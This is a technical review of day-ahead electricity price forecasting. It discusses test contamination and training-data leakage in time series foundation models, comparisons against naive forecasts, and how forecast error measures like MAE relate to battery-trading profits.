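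Gains over a naive forecast measured in 2023–2025 may not carry over to the winter of 2026. In Gandhi's model, an extra euro on the gas price adds 1.1 EUR to the German electricity price on windy days and 1.9 EUR on still ones. A forecasting model with a two-year calibration window no longer has any data from the 2022 crisis, so it has to relearn much of this relationship from the first weeks of high prices.

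### Was the test clean?

All these comparisons rely on the assumption that the test prices had no influence on the model, but in practice those prices often affect the choice of settings. Lago and colleagues found that many papers either choose a network's size by trying several on the test data or don't explain how they chose it.

Harkin and Liu chose their inputs by training a linear regression on 2019–2021, testing it on January–September 2022 and dropping weak inputs until the error stopped falling. They tuned the models' settings on the same nine months, which are also the last three quarters of their table. Dropping inputs lowered the error by 1.2%, and tuning lowered it by 1.2% to 5.75%, depending on the model. The reported 2022 errors are therefore probably a few percent too low, and the settings may have suited 2020 and 2021 less well. A test on data not used to choose the inputs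 or settings might have shown an even steeper decline in the models' advantage.

Choosing test days at random is another source of contamination. Harkin and Liu describe two earlier Irish studies that tested on 44 days drawn at random from a period of more than a year and trained on the rest. The training data then includes days just before and after most test days, with almost the same gas price and often similar weather, whereas a real forecaster never has data from the day after. Lago and colleagues recommend always testing on the last part of the data.

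With foundation models, the problem is harder to see because the developer did the training. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (2026) distinguishes direct leakage, where the training data included the test series, from indirect leakage, where it included a closely related series. Electricity prices are very prone to indirect leakage because neighbouring markets trade with each other. Belgian and French prices are so similar that a model trained on French prices for 2024 has in effect seen much of the Belgian prices for that year too.

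*Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) lists cases where models were tested on data they had been trained on. In one benchmark, some models had been trained on three of the test datasets, and their squared errors were "47% - 184% lower" than those of the best models that had not been trained on them. An error can't be 184% lower, so the figures probably mean that the second group's errors were 47% to 184% higher, which would make the first group's errors 32% to 65% lower. Another paper tested foundation models on a Spanish energy dataset that was in their training data. Lettner and colleagues report that the training data of the original Chronos models includes Spanish electricity prices.

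Lipiecki and Weron's results give a rough idea of how much leakage matters for day-ahead prices, because they include a version of Chronos-2 that was trained only on artificial data and so can't have memorised real prices. It was slightly more accurate than the standard version in Germany and Poland and slightly less accurate in Spain. Leakage could explain the Spanish difference of 0.29 EUR/MWh, or 2%, but a difference that small could have many other causes. TabPFN-3 was also trained only on artificial data, so leaked prices can't explain its lead. Lipiecki and Weron left out PriceFM, which Yu and colleagues trained on European electricity data, because its training data runs to 2024 and would have covered most of their test period.

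Prices recorded after a model's release cannot have been in its training data, but they may differ from older prices for unrelated reasons. If a foundation model released in 2025 had larger errors in the autumn of 2026, it may have lost the benefit of leakage (having seen the test prices in training), or prices may simply have doubled. Comparing it with a benchmark such as LEAR, refitted daily, over the same months can help tell these apart. If the foundation model's lead over LEAR shrinks soon after its training data ends, before the market changes, leakage is the more likely explanation.

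A clean test period doesn't make the type of data new. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) argues that a model familiar with a kind of series keeps that advantage when tested on later data. This familiarity helps someone forecasting German prices, and there is no reason to correct for it. But success on German prices is weak evidence about how well the model will forecast in a market unlike any in its training data.

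### What losing to a naive forecast shows

If a model loses to a naive forecast, anyone who wanted a low average error would have done better to copy past prices, provided those prices were available in time. Even very elaborate models can lose to a naive forecast. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* cites a study of data from cloud computing systems in which a seasonal naive forecast beat every foundation model tested, at every horizon.

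Losing to a naive forecast doesn't show that the method is bad. In Harkin and Liu's last quarter, the linear neuron had an rMAE of 0.79 with six months of training data and 1.01 with a year. The method was the same, but the longer window contained more prices from before the gas price rose.

A model that has yesterday's price among its inputs could reproduce the last-day naive forecast by giving that price a weight of 1 and everything else a weight of 0. If it has a larger error than the naive forecast, it has learned weights that didn't suit the test period. The cause may be too little data, outdated data, or a programming error, such as forecasts that are one hour out of step with the prices. These problems are worth checking for before giving up on the model, and comparing it with a naive forecast is often the quickest way to notice them.

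A losing model may also contain information that the naive forecast lacks. Suppose both forecasts are right on average, the naive forecast's errors have a standard deviation of 10 EUR/MWh and the model's 11, and the correlation between their errors is 0.5. The error of the simple average of the two forecasts then has a standard deviation of

√((10² + 11² + 2 × 0.5 × 10 × 11)/4) = 9.1,

which is 9% lower than the naive forecast's. The average beats the naive forecast as long as the correlation is below about 0.8.

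## Does a lower mean absolute error lead to better decisions?

A lower MAE doesn't always help power companies make better decisions about when to buy, sell or charge a battery. The 2022 review by Maciejowska and colleagues uses Murphy's 1993 distinction between a forecast's quality, meaning how well it matches what happens, and its value, meaning the benefit to whoever acts on it. Forecasters have no standard test of value, though they do have standard measures of quality.

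### The median and the mean

Suppose the price for one hour has a 90% chance of being 100 EUR/MWh and a 10% chance of being 600 EUR/MWh because a power plant fails. The median is 100, and the mean is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 600 = 150. Even a forecaster who knows these odds exactly has to choose which number to give as the point forecast.

Forecasting the median price gives the lowest expected MAE. If the price is more likely to end up above the forecast than below it, raising the forecast by 1 EUR reduces the absolute error more often than it increases it. This holds until the two chances are equal, which happens at the median. Squared error gives more weight to large misses and is lowest at the mean, where the misses above and below the forecast average out to zero.

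The table compares the two forecasts with a naive one, which copies the price of an earlier evening with the same odds.

| Forecast | MAE | RMSE | rMAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (median) | 50 | 158 | 0.56 |
| 150 (mean) | 90 | 150 | 1.00 |
| Copied price | 90 | 212 | 1.00 |

By MAE, a perfect forecast of the mean looks no better than copying an old price.

Suppose a supplier who needs power for that hour can buy it in advance for 130 EUR/MWh. A supplier who relies on the median forecast of 100 will wait for the auction and pay 150 on average. Relying on the mean forecast instead would lead the supplier to buy now and save 20 EUR/MWh on average, so the forecast with the higher MAE leads to the better decision here. The median is more useful to someone who wants to know what an ordinary evening costs, or who pays a penalty proportional to the size of the forecast error.

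Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, shows that MAE can rank a forecaster who ignores all information above one who knows the true process but reports the mean instead of the median. He simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and compared three forecasters. A statistician who knew the process forecast the true mean every day, an optimist always forecast 5, and a pessimist always forecast 0.05. The pessimist had the lowest MAE, at 0.96 against the statistician's 0.97. A forecaster who had the statistician's knowledge but gave the median had an MAE of 0.86. Gneiting therefore recommends either telling forecasters the score in advance or asking them for a specific quantity, such as the mean, and choosing a score that fits it.

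Electricity price studies differ in how they choose and apply error measures. *The role of probabilistic load and renewable prediction* uses RMSE as its main measure because market participants usually care about the mean. In *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices*, Hirsch and Ziel (2026) calculate the MAE from each model's median and the RMSE from its mean, in line with Gneiting's argument. Many other studies calculate both measures from a single forecast, so a model can score worse on one only because its developers optimized it for the other.

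### Are trading costs proportional to the error?

Lago and colleagues prefer absolute to squared errors because, they argue, costs, profits and risks in most electricity trading depend linearly on prices and forecast errors. A supplier who buys 10 MWh and has budgeted for 80 EUR/MWh overspends by 150 EUR if the price is 95 EUR/MWh, and by 300 EUR if it is 110. The second error is twice as large and costs twice as much, but squaring gives it four times the weight.

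This is a good argument against squaring when the aim is to describe how large the misses were, but a weaker one for using MAE to choose a forecast. If the price is 65 instead of 80, the supplier saves 150 EUR, yet MAE penalises this miss as much as the one at 95. When costs are linear in the price, the average cost depends on the average price, so a company that wants to minimise its average cost needs a forecast of the mean, which is the forecast that minimises expected squared error.

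A forecast error costs money only when it changes what someone does. The supplier in this example buys the same 10 MWh whatever the forecast, so a better forecast makes its budget more accurate but doesn't lower its bill.

### Getting the hours in the right order

A battery owner earns money by buying in a cheap hour and selling in an expensive one, so how the hours rank by price matters more than the price level. The table shows three forecasts for four hours, in EUR/MWh. The battery holds 1 MWh, and we assume for simplicity that it loses no energy.

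| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | MAE | Battery earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual price | 30 | 20 | 90 | 110 | | |
| Forecast 20 too high in every hour | 50 | 40 | 110 | 130 | 20.0 | 90 EUR |
| Forecast with small errors | 24 | 26 | 98 | 96 | 8.5 | 60 EUR |
| Last-day naive | 60 | 40 | 70 | 150 | 27.5 | 90 EUR |

The forecast with small errors has by far the lowest MAE, but it reverses the order of the two cheap hours and of the two expensive hours, so the owner buys at 30 and sells at 90. With either of the other two forecasts, the owner buys at 20 and sells at 110, which is the best possible trade.

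Other users would rank these forecasts differently. Suppose a factory can make money only when power costs less than 35 EUR/MWh, and has to call in its workers before the auction. Using the forecast with small errors, it would correctly run in the first two hours, but using either of the others, it would stay shut all day.

Even for a battery owner, the ranking of forecasts depends on how long the battery takes to charge. Hirsch and Ziel point out that if a battery charges fully in one hour, a forecast can be very wrong in 22 of the 24 hours and the owner can still earn the maximum, as long as the forecast identifies the cheapest and the most expensive hour. For a battery that takes two or four hours to charge, the forecast must identify several cheap and several expensive hours, so the same forecast may do very badly.

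*Statistical and economic evaluation of forecasts in electricity markets* (Maciejowska, Lipiecki and Uniejewski, 2025) compared 192 forecasts and found that MAE and RMSE were only weakly correlated with battery revenue. The correlation between the predicted and actual daily price curves was a better guide. A constant offset in the predicted prices changes neither that correlation nor when the battery charges and discharges.

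### Eleven models and one battery

Lipiecki and Weron's *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage*, described in the previous section, also measures how much forecasts from LEAR, the neural network and the nine foundation model variants would have earned in Germany, Poland and Spain from 2021 to 2025.

Each model runs a 1 MWh battery that loses about 5% of the energy when charging and another 5% when discharging. Every trade also costs 25 EUR for wear, maintenance and investment. Once a day, the trader looks for the buying hour and the later selling hour with the highest predicted profit,

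0.95 × selling price − buying price / 0.95 − 25,

and trades only if the result is positive. A forecast that is 20 EUR/MWh too high in every hour lowers this predicted profit by only 2 EUR, so it rarely changes the decision.

The choice between the median and the mean can matter more. Lipiecki and Weron use each model's median price. On the winter evening described above, with a night price of 80 EUR/MWh, the median of 100 gives a predicted profit of −14 EUR, so the battery stays idle. The mean of 150 gives a predicted profit of 33 EUR, which is also what the trade would earn on average.

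The trader can place *unlimited bids*, which accept whatever price the auction sets, or *limit orders*, which take their price limits from the model's probability forecast. With the widest limits, the trader is willing to buy at up to the forecast's 95th percentile and sell at no less than its 5th percentile. With the tightest limits, these are the 75th and 25th percentiles. The exchange executes both orders or neither. The table shows some of the German results, with total profits over five years in EUR.

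| | MAE (EUR/MWh) | Unlimited bids | Widest limits | Tightest limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 12.59 | 131,919 | 121,026 | 80,768 |
| TabPFN-TS-3 | 12.81 | 132,716 | 125,903 | 85,416 |
| Neural network | 14.58 | 130,434 | 122,825 | 86,123 |
| Mitra | 15.69 | 126,564 | 107,863 | 61,019 |
| LEAR | 15.93 | 128,843 | 115,036 | 74,324 |
| Chronos-2 | 16.13 | 129,689 | 122,257 | 85,528 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 18.79 | 124,305 | 98,639 | 56,884 |
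| Moirai-2 | 21.84 | 121,823 | 115,909 | 72,350 |
| Perfect foresight | 0 | 143,474 | | |

TabPFN-3's MAE was 42% lower than Moirai-2's, but with unlimited bids it earned only 8% more. Even Moirai-2, the least accurate model, earned 85% of what a trader with perfect foresight would have earned, and the best model earned 92.5%. The most profitable hours are probably easy to guess on most days, because solar power lowers midday prices and demand raises evening prices. In Poland, the models earned between 81% and 86% of the maximum, and in Spain between 77% and 83%.

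The financial gains are modest. TabPFN-3's MAE was 3.3 EUR/MWh lower than LEAR's, and this brought in an extra 3,076 EUR per megawatt-hour of battery over five years, or about 615 EUR a year.

A lower MAE sometimes went with a lower profit. Chronos-2 had a slightly higher MAE than LEAR but earned 0.7% more with unlimited bids, 6% more with the widest limits and 15% more with the tightest. Mitra had the lowest MAE of the three models but earned the least in every case.

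MAE was still a useful guide to profits from unlimited bids. Across all 11 models, the rank correlation between MAE and profit was 0.87 in Germany, 0.88 in Poland and 0.86 in Spain (1 would mean identical rankings). With the tightest limits, the correlations fell to 0.47, 0.58 and 0.55. Small differences in profit may also be due to chance. Lipiecki and Weron test the differences in error for significance, but not the differences in profit, and they advise caution about the exact order of models that earned nearly the same.

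Profits from limit orders depend on the model's whole probability forecast, which the MAE doesn't measure. The clearest example is TimesFM-2.5, which had a lower MAE than Moirai-2 but earned 15% less with the widest limits. It predicts only nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%, so it has no 5% or 95% quantile to use as a limit. It earned exactly the same with the widest and next-widest limits, presumably because it used the same quantiles for both.

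These results come from one battery design and one family of trading strategies.

### More evidence that accuracy and profit can diverge

Chȩć and colleagues found similarly small profit gains with another battery, in Germany and Spain from 2019 to 2023. Their new method for forecasting the slow-moving part of the price reduced the MAE by 3–12% compared with the older method, but raised profits by only about 1%. They conclude that the older models identified the cheapest and most expensive hours almost as well.

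In the Spanish results, a company choosing between two simpler models by MAE would have picked the less profitable one. LEAR's MAE was 6% lower than that of the 15-coefficient regression, but LEAR earned 79.4% of the perfect-foresight profit, while the regression earned 83.0%. The difference was worth about 2,000 EUR over the five years.

In *Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting*, Serafin and Nitka (2025) tested a method for choosing which past days to fit a model to. The method had the lowest RMSE in nearly every year and market, but it didn't earn the most by any of their measures. In Germany, they saw no correlation between how much a method improved the RMSE and how much it improved profit per trade. The link was clearer in Spain and New England, but even there only the most accurate methods earned more than the benchmark.

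### Why trading profit is not a reliable measure of accuracy

Hirsch and Ziel show that ranking models by profit instead of MAE can also go wrong. They start from a standard requirement for scoring probability forecasts. A score is *proper* if forecasters can't improve their expected score by reporting anything other than what they believe. It is *strictly proper* if any other report makes their expected score worse.

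Profits from limit orders fail even the weaker requirement, because a forecaster can earn more by exaggerating the uncertainty. Suppose the price in the buying hour averages 50 EUR/MWh and the price in the selling hour 100. Both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, and they are independent. With the tightest limits, an honest forecast leads to these results for 1 MWh, ignoring losses and operating costs:

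- The exchange accepts each order with a probability of 75%, and both with a probability of 56%.
- The average price difference on the days when the trade goes through is 58.5 EUR.
- The expected profit is 0.56 × 58.5 = 32.9 EUR a day.

If the forecaster doubles the stated uncertainty, the limits move further out and the exchange accepts both orders 83% of the time. The average price difference falls to 53.5 EUR because less favourable trades also go through, but the expected profit rises to 44.4 EUR, 35% more than with the true forecast. When Hirsch and Ziel simulated smaller price differences and more volatile prices, exaggerating the uncertainty could lower profits, because the battery then made more trades at a loss.

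The strategy also ignores that prices within a day tend to rise and fall together. If every price turns out 60 EUR/MWh higher than forecast, the difference between the hours is unchanged and the trade would be as profitable as expected, but the battery stays idle because the buying price is above its limit. The linked orders that EPEX SPOT offers avoid this problem because they depend on the combined result of the two trades.

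Unlimited bids don't reward exaggeration in this way, but very different forecasts can lead to the same trades and therefore the same profit. Profit from these bids is not a strictly proper score, because many false forecasts can earn as much as a true one.

With the tightest limits, Lipiecki and Weron's neural network earned more than every foundation model in all three markets, but TabPFN-3's probability forecasts were 12–15% better than the network's by a strictly proper score. The network may have earned more partly because its predicted ranges were wider, so the exchange accepted more of its orders. Lipiecki and Weron note that these profits are not proper scores.

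A model can also earn high profits while misjudging risk. In Hirsch and Ziel's German test, which ran from the end of 2018 to 2023, a version of LEAR earned the most in the two most cautious settings. But the share of days on which its profit fell below the level it had predicted for bad days differed from the intended share by 17–23 percentage points, compared with 6–12 points for the models with the best statistical scores.

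Hirsch and Ziel recommend judging forecasts first by strictly proper scores, then by the quality of the decisions, and then by profits. They accept that a trader who owns one battery and will keep using it the same way could reasonably rank models by profit alone. But anyone whose batteries or contracts may change needs a forecast that is good in general.

### What a naive forecast earns

Studies of trading profits seldom include a naive forecast. Lipiecki and Weron don't report one, but Hirsch and Ziel do. They turned the last-week naive into a probability forecast by adding errors it had made in the past. The table compares its accuracy with that of LEAR and of their best model, which adds nonlinear effects and a predicted distribution. The last column shows how many hours off each forecast was in picking the cheapest and the most expensive hour, with the two errors added together and averaged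 over all days.

| | MAE (EUR/MWh) | Hours off, cheapest plus dearest |
|---|---|---|
| Last-week naive | 34.49 | 10.5 |
| LEAR | 16.22 | 6.3 |
| Best model | 14.74 | 5.3 |

With limit orders, the naive forecast earned nearly as much total profit as LEAR, although its MAE was more than twice as high. Hirsch and Ziel show the profits only in a chart, so the exact gap is unknown. Their best model earned more than either forecast.

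The naive forecast was clearly worse at finding the right hours, so something else must explain its profit. Picking the wrong hour may often cost little. If the price is 22 EUR/MWh at three in the morning and 20 at one in the afternoon, choosing the wrong one is a ten-hour error but loses only 2 EUR/MWh. The naive forecast's large past errors may also have helped by giving it wide price limits, which this strategy rewards. The result shows that a naive forecast can be worth a lot to a battery owner, but not that it is nearly as good a forecast as LEAR's.

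### Building the decision into the model

A company that knows how it will use a forecast can fit the model for that use. Serafin and Weron (2024), in *Loss functions in regression models*, studied how the loss function, the quantity a regression minimises when it is fitted, affects profit and risk in day-ahead trading with a battery. They used German prices from 2021 to 2024 and included realistic operating costs. Their evidence favours a loss that adds a quadratic penalty to the absolute errors when the forecast gets the sign of a price difference wrong. If the evening price is 40 EUR/MWh above the noon price, a forecast that puts it 10 below gets the extra penalty, but one that puts it 80 above does not. The absolute errors keep the forecast close to actual prices, and the penalty discourages errors that would make the battery buy at the higher price and sell at the lower one.

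A company can also keep its models as they are and choose between them by how they perform in the hours it trades. *Ranking probabilistic forecasting models with different loss functions* (Serafin and Uniejewski, 2024) tested this with nine probability forecasts for the German market. Each day, the study used the forecast that had done best over the previous 30 days, and it compared several ways of judging which was best. Judging the models by how often the actual prices in the buying and selling hours had stayed within their price limits was the most profitable for almost every width of those limits. Judging them by average accuracy over all hours earned less per megawatt-hour.

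Hirsch and Ziel's argument implies that this definition has the same flaw as the limit orders, because a model can raise its score by predicting wider ranges. The model with the highest score may be the most profitable for this strategy without being the most accurate.
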